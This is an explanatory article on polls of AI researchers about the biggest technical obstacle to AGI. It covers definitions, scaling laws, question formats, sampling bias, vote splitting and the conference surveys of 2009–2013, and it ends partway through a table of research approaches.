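# Polls of AI researchers on the biggest technical obstacle to artificial general intelligence

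## What these polls ask and what the four usual answers mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Since 2009, surveys have asked AI researchers when it will arrive and, less often, what stands in its way. The obstacles they name mostly fall into four groups. Some researchers think the field needs new algorithms, some more data, some more hardware, and some think it already has the right ideas and only has to apply them on a larger scale. Few polls ask directly for the single largest obstacle. Most ask a related question, such as which research approaches will contribute most, or how much slower progress would have been with less of some input.

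### The target

The term AGI comes from a small group of researchers who wanted to build general thinking machines in the 1990s, when their colleagues found that goal faintly embarrassing. Musser describes how its meaning has since shifted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). A system's generality is separate from its level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because those early models were general, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, one of the AGI pioneers, doesn't apply the term to any system that has to read the entire Internet to learn.

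Survey designers have tried to avoid this dispute by using their own term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a definition for their 2012–13 poll because existing terms would have tied the questionnaire to particular camps. Their HLMI "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The research group AI Impacts used the term in its 2016 survey, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a stricter definition, under which machines must do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave most of its respondents a definition between the two: machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

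What counts as an obstacle depends on the target. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those tasks include wiring a new house, so HLMI would not have arrived if robots were too clumsy to do that, or if machines did every task well but cost twice a human worker's wage.

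*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, leaving out physical skills and economic value. It scores ten abilities drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and zero out of ten on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A researcher who uses this definition has good reason to name memory as the main gap. The equal weights are a choice, though, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the standard itself, arguing that human cognition is not general either. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which would make slow learning the problem to fix.

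The wording of a question can change the forecasts even within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at all tasks and others when they would do so in all occupations. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The researchers could not explain the gap, since the two events are nearly the same.

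### Compute, data and scaling laws

Understanding the four answers requires some knowledge of how developers build a language model. The model is a neural network, made of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called parameters or weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, with selected examples or with rewards for good output. "Compute" means both the amount of calculation this takes and the hardware that performs it.

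A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as compute rises. In a common form it reads

L(C) = E + k · C^(−a)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable error by the same proportion. If a were 0.1, ten times the compute would leave about 79% of it. The law concerns error on text, and turning that into a forecast of abilities takes a further step.

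Algorithmic progress is improvement from better methods with compute and data held fixed. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers usually estimate it as the gain in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain, much as economists estimate productivity growth from the output that labour and capital don't explain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used this method and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

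### The four answers

Someone who answers "new algorithms" thinks present methods would fall short of AGI at any affordable size. The usual example of such an algorithm is the Transformer, a network design that began to displace the older LSTM in 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from training small versions of both, that at 2017 compute levels the Transformer needed about 77 times less compute for the same result. Someone who gives this answer would fund researchers and many cheap experiments with unfamiliar designs.

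Respondents who choose data think the biggest obstacle is a shortage of training data. A general model may read medical scans poorly until its developers train it on a large collection of them, and the same could hold for skills that people seldom write down. On this view, money would go to collecting, licensing and labelling data, and to synthetic data, which programs generate to imitate real data.

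"More hardware" can mean more chips, faster chips or cheaper computation, and surveys differ in which of these they ask about. Müller and Bostrom listed "faster computing hardware" as an option, while Grace and colleagues asked about the falling cost of computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Someone who thinks even that growth is too slow would fund chip factories, data centres and power stations.

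The fourth answer, known ideas awaiting scale, is a claim about method rather than a call for hardware. A researcher can want faster chips in order to try something not yet feasible, such as simulating a whole brain, whereas a believer in scaling thinks today's recipe would reach AGI if developers increased compute, data and parameters together. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) give a small-scale example in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They combined existing methods into a training recipe, fitted a curve to the early part of a run, and found that the curve predicted performance out to 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour). After such a result, the natural next step is a much bigger run of the same kind.

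Few laboratories rely on only one answer. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as saying that he puts half the effort into scaling and half into innovation, and expects to need both.

### Where the answers overlap

Polls that make researchers choose one of these answers treat them as mutually exclusive, but evidence on algorithmic progress suggests that they overlap. Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in total, and two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer gave a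 factor of 352 at 2023 compute levels, and changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data gave another factor of 3.7. The figures for 2023 are extrapolations, because the largest models tested had under 30 million parameters.

If the result holds, "algorithms or hardware?" often has no clear answer, because the better algorithm helps only those who own the hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. It also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that depend heavily on compute because compute was growing while they searched. Data is similarly hard to separate from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues count the second of the two changes, Chinchilla scaling, as algorithmic progress, though it consisted largely of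 giving models more data for their size.

Training a language model to reason is an even harder case. Developers take a pre-trained model and have it write several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour those that scored above average. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a first version, R1-Zero, this way. The company rewarded only correct answers and proper format, and gave the model no human-written solutions to copy. R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly and mixed languages. To fix this in the full model, the company added thousands of conversational examples and another round of reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

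People who think AGI needs new algorithms can call reinforcement learning a new training method that produced abilities pre-training had not, but those who favor scale can reply that the method is decades old and developers just began using more compute for it. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its compute for this stage more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3. People who emphasize data can also claim some of the credit, because of the conversational examples used in training.

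Khatri and colleagues' own formula offers a partial way to separate the claims. They model the rate at which a system solves problems as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute that yields half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Several popular refinements altered the speed of the climb and hardly touched the ceiling, and more compute could substitute for those. Other changes raised the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision lifted A from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that no amount of extra compute would have bought under the old recipe. The experiments held the model and its training data fixed and mostly concerned mathematics problems, so they cannot tell anyone where the ceiling for general intelligence lies.

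### What each question format can reveal

A single-choice question, which lets each respondent pick one item from a list, directly shows which answer ranks first. It doesn't show how close each respondent came to picking another answer, and the options listed affect the result. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises that options should cover all reasonable answers and not overlap. The four usual answers overlap, because a researcher who thinks today's methods need a hundred times more chips could honestly choose either hardware or scale.

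Müller and Bostrom instead let people tick as many of 17 entries as they liked. A tick doesn't show how strongly someone holds a view, so an item everyone finds mildly useful can beat one that a third find decisive. People also tick too few items. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only 'Select Some That Apply'* describes a 2018 experiment in which half of 4,581 American adults ticked items on a list of bad experiences and half answered yes or no to each. Ticking produced figures about 8 percentage points lower on average, but almost the same ranking. The ranking may change more for opinions. In an earlier Pew test on personal traits, one statement fell from 78% and second place under yes-or-no to 44% and fourth place under ticking.

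Rating scales ask respondents to score each factor separately, so they can mark every factor as most important, a weakness that Colorado College's *Question Format* points out. The 2022 Georgetown University survey discussed in Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), *Resource Democratization*, partly avoids this problem. Its respondents rated compute, data and talent, and also named the first thing they would spend money on if their project's budget doubled. The budget question forces a choice, but it concerns the respondent's own project, and what that project needs most may not be the main obstacle to AGI.

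Agree-or-disagree questions present one statement at a time. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, though this may be a mild problem among scientists, since Pew Research Center finds the habit strongest among less educated people. A bigger drawback for these polls is that researchers can disagree that scaling is enough without saying what is missing.

In counterfactual questions, respondents estimate how much progress there would have been with a different supply of some input. Grace and colleagues had respondents imagine half as much of each of five inputs over the past decade. The answers can be compared across inputs, but they describe only the past. If one input was the binding constraint, halving another might have slowed progress only slightly, even if that other input matters much more later. Comparing inputs also requires the same question about each one. Gelles and colleagues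 note that a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee included a question about unlimited compute but no equivalent for data or talent, so its results could not be used to rank the three.

In free-text polls, respondents name whatever comes to mind without a list to prompt them, and someone then has to sort the replies into categories. Two members of the Georgetown team independently coded the 85 replies to their one open question, then settled their differences. Sorting can determine which obstacle ranks first, because a reply like "learning from fewer examples" could go under algorithms or data.

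### Who gets asked and who replies

A sampling frame is the list from which a pollster draws the people to invite. Ideally, according to Gallup, the list covers the whole population, the pollster draws names at random, and everyone has a known probability of selection. No complete list of AI researchers exists, so pollsters build substitutes. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, a list that leaves out company engineers who do not publish. Gelles and colleagues found 27,172 authors with American affiliations and added 3,894 industry researchers from LinkedIn profiles.

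The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. A low rate skews the results only if people who reply think differently from those who don't, a problem called self-selection. To limit it, the team paid participants and kept its invitations vague about the subject. It found no large bias when it checked.

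Müller and Bostrom's poll shows how self-selection can affect results. They invited four groups, and the response rate ranged from 10% of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence to 65% of the people at two AGI conferences in Oxford. The conference-goers made up a fifth of those invited and 42% of those who answered. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that the keenest group specialised in building general intelligence. The groups did not differ significantly on most research approaches, so the effect on those results is limited. But 46% of the AGI group selected whole brain emulation and none of the most-cited authors did, so the overall figure of 29% for that item depends heavily on who responded.

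A poll open to anyone who comes across it has no sampling frame and no response rate. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as saying that a margin of sampling error is misleading for such a sample. Thousands of votes do not solve this problem, because the respondents are still volunteers.

The polls since 2009 vary widely in size. Müller and Bostrom list two early polls that collected 21 and 35 paper forms. The latest is the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also polls superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes its questions, and AIMultiple gives the turnout. There are also one-question polls, interviews, and two votes, in 2022 and 2025, on whether scaling current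 methods is enough.

| Year | Who was asked | Answers | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Attendees of the AGI-09 conference | 21 | Paper questionnaire, not anonymous |
| 2011 | Attendees of the Winter Intelligence Conference | 35 | Paper questionnaire, anonymous |
| 2012–13 | Attendees of AI theory and AGI conferences, Greek AI researchers, most-cited AI authors | 170 | Tick all that apply |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues | 2,778 in 2023 | Counterfactual |
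| 2022 | AI researchers in the United States | 410 complete, 123 partial | Ratings, agreement scales, one first-priority choice, one free-text question |
| 2026 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 205 experts, 52 superforecasters, 601 members of the public | Forecasts, with a question on what would enable or block AGI by 2040 |

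## One-question polls and how the list of answers shapes the winner

The simplest way to learn what AI researchers consider the biggest obstacle to AGI is to ask them that one question and offer a few answers. Anyone with a social media account can do this in a minute. X, formerly Twitter, allows up to four answers of 25 characters each, which is enough for "new algorithms", "more data", "more hardware" and "scale what we have". Such a poll would address the question more directly than any of the large surveys.

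Nobody seems to have run a one-question poll of AI researchers on the biggest obstacle to AGI and published its wording, options, vote count and result. Informal polls of researchers or their followers were mostly about when AGI would arrive. Polls about obstacles either had other respondents or concerned something other than AGI. These obstacle polls are still useful because anyone can regroup their answers and see whether the winner changes.

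### The documented polls

In January 2018 the data science website KDnuggets (2018) asked its readers, "When will AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) be reached?" More than 1,200 people voted: 22.5% chose 10 years or less, 20.1% chose 11 to 20 years, 23.9% chose 21 to 50, 14.3% chose 51 to 100, 7.5% chose more than 100, and 11.7% chose never. The results don't separate researchers from other readers.

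Attendees of a conference on human-level AI in Prague gave shorter timelines. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), 37% expected human-level AI within 10 years, 28% said 20 years and 2% said never. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran a similar poll by email after an AGI conference in 2011. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* (2018) reports 60 participants, who answered one question about when AGI would appear and one about whether it would benefit humankind.

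*My hobby*, an essay on amateur polling, describes how in late 2024 its author asked 38 people in the hall at NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, what the letters AGI stand for. Only 24 knew. Most of the others didn't try to guess, though a few offered "artificial generative intelligence". Any four-answer poll about AGI has little room for a definition, so some voters would be naming the obstacle to a goal they don't recognise.

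SuperAI, a technology conference in Singapore, ran a poll on the top blockers to real-world AI deployment in 2025, rather than on obstacles to reaching AGI. Data constraints tied with hardware limitations or cost at 25% each, followed by reasoning reliability (16.7%), public resistance or misunderstanding (14.2%), and integration with physical systems (9.2%). Regulatory barriers and a lack of standard interfaces got 5% each. The percentages are consistent with 120 replies. "Data constraints" covered quality, access and privacy, so a respondent at a hospital with messy records might have chosen it even if they thought the AI itself was good enough.

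The closest wording comes from a prediction market, where people bet play money on how a question will turn out. Manifold's *What will be the main constraint to AI development in 2028?* lists seven answers. Traders gave diminishing returns a 28% chance of winning, semiconductor availability 23%, "something else" 16%, energy consumption 14%, data 9%, an algorithmic breakthrough 9% and no constraint 1.6%. The market will pay out according to a poll of Manifold users in early 2029, so its 20 or so traders are betting on how other users will vote.

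### How similar answers split a vote

Suppose a pollster asks 100 researchers to name the biggest obstacle, and 55 of them think the field needs new ideas. The pollster offers five answers: "learning algorithm", "memory", "world models" (models a system uses to predict how its surroundings will behave), "hardware" and "data". The 55 split 20, 18 and 17 among the first three, so hardware wins with 25 votes, and data gets the other 20. If the pollster had offered "new algorithms" in place of the first three answers, it would have won with 55 votes, even though no researcher's opinion had changed.

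The number of labels needed to reverse a result is easy to work out. If a camp with share s splits evenly over m answers, each answer gets s/m, and a rival with share h comes first whenever

h > s/m

With s at 55 and h at 25, the camp that wants new ideas still wins if the list splits it evenly in two, because each half gets 27.5. If the list splits it evenly in three, each part gets about 18.3 and hardware wins. If the pollster also split the hardware vote into 13 for "chips" and 12 for "electricity", "learning algorithm" and "data" would tie for first with 20 each.

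The same thing happens with real results. The table regroups the answers in three of the documented polls.

| Poll | Leading answer as listed | Answers combined | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets | 21 to 50 years, 23.9% | 10 years or less; 11 to 20 years | 42.6% |
| SuperAI | Data and hardware, 25% each | Reasoning reliability; integration with physical systems | 25.9% |
| Manifold, constraint in 2028 | Diminishing returns, 28% | Semiconductors; energy | 37% |

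KDnuggets' headline also depends on grouping, since the 67% who expected AGI within 50 years is the sum of three answers. SuperAI's organisers combined data and hardware, reported that half of respondents had named one or the other, and concluded that infrastructure and "not model architecture" was now the main constraint. But respondents couldn't choose model architecture, because it wasn't on the list. The closest answers were AI systems' weaknesses in reasoning reliably and working in the physical world. If there were 120 replies, those two together received one more than either data or hardware alone.

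The Manifold odds are chances of winning, not shares of a vote, but they also depend on how the answers are grouped. Someone who thinks returns diminish when the field runs out of new methods could add "algorithmic breakthrough" to "diminishing returns" and get 37%, the same as semiconductors and energy.

Combining answers isn't always fairer. The 55 researchers in the example may agree only that something is missing, and a laboratory building better memory would hire different people from one building world models. Hardware was the most common single answer, even though more researchers saw a need for new ideas of some kind. Pollsters should make clear whether they are asking about particular obstacles or kinds of obstacle, which is hard to do with 25 characters per answer.

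The labels can also be hard to tell apart. Demis Hassabis has named several things that AGI still needs, including continual learning (learning new things during use and keeping them) and world models. Bouchard (2025) says in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. A list with both terms would split the votes of people who agree with him, and a single-choice poll would make them leave out world models. Ben Goertzel would have had trouble with the four usual answers. He told the World Economic Forum that he didn't think AGI needed fundamentally new algorithms, but that researchers had to connect the existing ones differently. He could have voted for known ideas because the algorithms already exist, or for new algorithms because nobody has yet connected them in the way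 he thinks AGI needs.

Other voting formats reduce the problem. In a ranked ballot, voters put the answers in order, and the least popular answer is eliminated each round, with its votes going to each voter's next choice. If all 55 researchers ranked the three new ideas above hardware and data, one of those ideas would win the last round with at least 55 votes to 45. People can also judge each answer separately. Traders in Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* did this for possible causes of a slowdown, giving diminishing algorithmic advances 81%, strict regulation 72%, hardware limitations 59% and a shortage of training data 57%. In the single-winner market, "algorithmic breakthrough" had only 9%. The two markets cover different events and have different traders, so the format explains only part of the gap.

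Pol.is, an online polling tool, even lets participants write the statements. Others then agree, disagree or pass on each one, as *LessWrong Poll on AGI* explained when it announced a poll on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. *Poll Results on AGI* reports that 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements. Two similar statements couldn't take votes from each other, because nobody had to choose between them, but the result is a list of majorities with no single winner.

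### Closed lists, answer order and missing answers

Vote splitting occurs even when every voter has a fixed opinion, but survey experiments show that the list can also influence what people say they think. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the classic experiments in the 1970s and described them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, they asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, giving half of them a list and letting the other half answer freely. They had drawn up the list before fuel ran short in the hard winter of 1977, when the survey took place, so it didn't include the energy shortage. About a fifth of the people who answered freely named the shortage, compared with almost nobody who saw the list.

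Schuman and Jacqueline Scott later tested the opposite case in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They listed four problems that hardly anyone named unprompted and told people they could name a different one. About 60% still picked one of the four. The share choosing the quality of public schools rose from about 1% without the list to 32% with it.

Pew Research Center found a milder version of this after the 2008 presidential election, when it asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy got 58% when voters heard a list of five issues and 35% when they answered in their own words. Only 8% of those who heard the list named an issue outside it, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words. The economy came first both ways, so the list changed the size of its lead but not the winner.

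None of these experiments involved AI researchers, who have thought about AI far more than most voters have thought about national problems. Firm opinions should make them less open to suggestion, but they still can't vote for an answer that isn't on the list. Schuman and Presser dealt with this problem by first asking the question without a list, then building one from the replies. When they did this for a question about what people want from a job, the open and list versions gave closer results, though some differences remained.

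The order of the answers matters too. People who read a list tend to favour the answers near the top, while people who hear one tend to favour those near the end. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin demonstrated the first tendency in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987) by reversing a printed list of qualities a child might have. Respondents picked the early items as the most important more often, whichever items those were. Formal surveys shuffle the list for each respondent. A pollster who reads out four answers in a conference hall can do the same with a few printed cards. A poll that shows everyone the same order gives the first answer a small advantage, and a few percentage points may be enough to win a close race between four or five answers.

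Many short polls also leave out "don't know". Schuman and Presser found that offering it typically raised the share who chose it by around 20 percentage points. Roughly three in ten Americans gave an opinion on an obscure farm trade bill when the option was missing, compared with about one in ten when it was offered. The balance of opinion among the rest usually changed little. Middle positions gained 10 to 20 points when the interviewer mentioned them, and they also drew about equally from both sides. On this evidence, omitting "don't know" or "several equally" mostly makes respondents look more certain than they are. It could still change the ranking if one answer attracted more of the undecided people than the others did, for example if many researchers chose "new algorithms" only because they had no better idea.

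The share of experts who choose "don't know" varies between polls. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, offered the option in a 2023 survey on whether AGI would arrive by 2040, and only 6% chose it. But 97 of the 328 experts in the wider survey had skipped the AGI questions, some perhaps because they didn't know. In the Pol.is poll on LessWrong, 30% of voters passed on whether AI needs a bigger focus on technical research, while 64% agreed that it does.

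Small changes to the question can shift results as much as the list of answers does. *My hobby* asked Americans three versions of a question about a world of plenty. When robots did the unwanted work, 51% were in favour and 25% were against. When the goods appeared by magic, the figures were 38% and 34%, and when everyone earned ten times more, they were 39% and 19%. AI Impacts guarded against this in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by asking about human-level AI in three different ways, which a one-question poll cannot do.

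### What a margin of error covers

A poll with 300 votes will often come with a margin of error, which estimates how far a random sample is likely to stray from the group it came from. The usual formula for a 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share that chose an answer and n is the number of votes. If 40% of 300 voters choose "new algorithms", the margin is about 5.5 percentage points, so the range runs from 34.5% to 45.5%. If someone drew many random samples of that size, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share.

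The margin of error for a lead is larger than for a single answer's share, because a vote gained by one answer is often lost by another. If "new algorithms" had 40% of the 300 votes and "more hardware" had 35%, the 5-point lead would have a margin of nearly 10 points, too wide to show which was ahead. The KDnuggets poll had 1,200 votes, but its most common answer led the next by 1.4 points, with a margin of about 3.9. At NeurIPS, 24 of 38 answers were correct, which is 63% with a margin of about 15 points. That margin is just wide enough to include the author's prediction that half the attendees wouldn't know the term.

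All of this assumes random selection, but on social media voters select themselves. Suppose 30% of an account's followers believe that scaling is enough, and they are twice as likely to vote as everyone else. Scaling will then get about 46% of the votes. With 30,000 votes, the margin of error would shrink to about half a point, but the result would still be 16 points too high. The margin of error also doesn't account for a missing answer, similar answers that split one camp's votes, or the advantage of being first on the list.

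### Speed, frankness and a forced priority

The best argument for such polls is speed. *My hobby* describes a poll that settled an argument among friends, taken by walking around a conference hall and repeated with 115 people a year later. Opinion on AI can change faster than a large survey can track. The same pollster found that the share of Americans who think superhuman AI is possible rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% about half a year later. If a pollster keeps the wording, the list and the place the same, much of the bias should also stay the same, and the change between polls can be more reliable than either result. This works only if the same sort of people keep answering, which is more likely at an annual conference than on an account that is gaining followers.

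It is harder to show that short polls get franker answers. An anonymous vote lets a company researcher express doubt about the company's strategy without colleagues finding out, but a hallway interview doesn't. The NeurIPS pollster noticed that people responded more or less enthusiastically depending on which companion came along. No one appears to have asked AI researchers about obstacles both anonymously and in person and compared the results. Long surveys can also be anonymous, so any gain in frankness from anonymity wouldn't be specific to short polls.

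Forcing people to choose one answer produces a clear first place, which ratings often don't. This is most useful when the decision being informed is also a single choice, such as where to spend the next dollar. It is less useful when the inputs work together. The forum question *To what extent is AGI bottlenecked on data, compute, insight, or other factors?* asks whether ten times the compute, or twenty times the data, might be worth one massive insight. A researcher could answer that precisely without ranking any one of the three first.

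A pollster could keep most of the speed of a one-question poll and avoid the worst of the vote splitting by asking two short questions. The pollster would first ask whether today's methods would reach AGI with enough compute and data, with "don't know" among the answers. Those who said no would then be asked to describe what is missing in their own words. In the example of 100 researchers, the pollster would count the 55 who want new ideas as one group before the second question divided them.

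## Polls of conference attendees, 2009 to 2013

Polls of AI researchers on human-level AI go back at least to 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues how many years away it was. He also asked what brain studies would contribute to machine intelligence. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked attendees when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 who answered, 5 said people already did, 26 said it could take a century or more, and 19 said it would never happen. The organisers didn't publish these figures, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them. The question let attendees estimate how long ignorance of the brain would last, but not say whether it was the main obstacle. Three polls between 2009 and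 2013 gave researchers a wider choice of routes to AGI, though none asked directly what the obstacles were.

### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a poll of 21 attendees at AGI-09, a conference for people trying to build general AI, held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology organisations, two were researchers at large companies, one was a nonprofit administrator and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were doing AI research. According to *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the poll's organisers adapted their questionnaire from one that had gathered climate experts' judgments about aerosols, and 18 of the 21 attendees also answered follow-up questions by email.

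The question about routes to AGI offered eight answers. Seven were single methods: neural networks, probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, evolutionary learning, a large store of hand-coded knowledge, mathematical theory and nonlinear dynamical systems. The eighth was an integrative design that combined several of these. Sources differ on what respondents had to judge. Goertzel and colleagues give the question as "What kind of technical work should be prioritized?", while AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a question about which software paradigm the first AGIs would use. The two versions could draw different answers, because a respondent could expect one paradigm to produce the first AGI and still want to fund another.

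A strong majority favoured the integrative design. Probability theory was the most popular single method, but only a few people chose it. The result is hard to interpret because the integrative answer overlapped with all the others. Someone who thought AGI needed neural networks plus logic would choose it, as would someone who wanted evolution plus a knowledge base, though the two might agree only that no single method was enough. Ben Goertzel, one of the three organisers, also favoured integration.

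The organisers came closer to asking about obstacles when they asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. (Some forms said $1 billion because of a typing error.) The forecasts changed by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and one said that "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment". Several expected that much money to slow the field down, partly because scholars would concentrate on money and administration. Some pointed to failed projects that had been well funded and had followed a single guiding paradigm, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme.

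If a lack of money had been the main obstacle, that much funding should have brought the predicted dates forward a long way. It would also have bought a great deal of hardware and data, so few respondents can have thought that a shortage of either was the main obstacle. This inference is loose, because the comments that Goertzel and colleagues quote are mostly about researchers and the choice of paradigm, and some respondents may not have thought of spending the money on chips. AI Impacts also suspects that people at such a conference were unusually optimistic about timing, and extra funding could save fewer years for anyone who already expected AGI soon.

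### The Oxford survey of 2011

For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at the Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to the usual meaning of AGI because it doesn't require physical skills.

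Respondents answered the question "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" by circling one of three answers. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), 12 chose a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 chose a completely artificial design, as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. If opinion had been evenly divided, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 61% of the time. Combining the first two answers gives a clearer result, with 20 of the 32 expecting the first such machine to owe a lot to biology.

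Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone that would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Such a milestone marks the point at which the respondent thinks the hardest part is over. Of the 24 answers in the report, 10 mentioned an emulated brain or a machine with the intelligence of an animal, such as a mouse, rat, dog, crow, monkey or ape. Others named a toddler-level AI, an AI that could do AI research as well as a person, and agreement that scientists understood the brain's core algorithms. One person listed quantum computers and far cheaper conventional computing, along with toddler-level intelligence. Nobody named more training data, although one answer included the "semantic web", a plan to publish web pages that machines could interpret.

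Most of these milestones don't reveal what the respondent thought was missing. A researcher waiting for rat-level intelligence might have thought it needed a new algorithm, a better brain scanner or a much bigger computer. The paper describes the survey as an informal poll of a self-selected group and notes that some attendees had come in groups that probably shared opinions.

### Müller and Bostrom's list of approaches

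The third poll was much larger and offered a longer list. Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses.

| Group | Who they were | When invited | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, mostly theorists and often critical of claims that progress would be easy | November 2012 | 43 of 88 |
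| AGI | Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, mostly technical researchers who wanted the field to return to general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers | April 2013 | 26 of 250 |
| TOP100 | The most-cited living authors in AI, mostly technical and senior | May 2013 | 29 of 100 |

The first question was about the "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI" (machines able to do most human professions). Respondents could select several.

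| Entry | Share who ticked it | Meaning (not on the form) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | The study of how minds perceive, learn and reason |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Designs that join memory, reasoning, perception and other functions |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Methods taken from models of how brains compute |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Simple connected units that learn by adjusting their connections |
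| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | More calculation in the same time |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Big collections of examples to learn from |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | AI that learns and acts through a body |
| Other method(s) currently completely unknown | 32.5% | Ideas nobody has had yet |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | A detailed software copy of a brain |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% | Programs that vary candidate solutions and keep the best |
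| Other method(s) currently known to at least one investigator | 23.7% | Ideas that some researcher already has |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Programs that reason by formal rules |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% | Mathematics of the shortest program that produces given data |
| No method will ever contribute to this aim | 17.8% | HLMI is out of reach |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% | Many simple agents that solve problems together |
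| Robotics | 4.1% | Machines that act in the physical world |
| Bayesian nets | 2.6% | Diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another |

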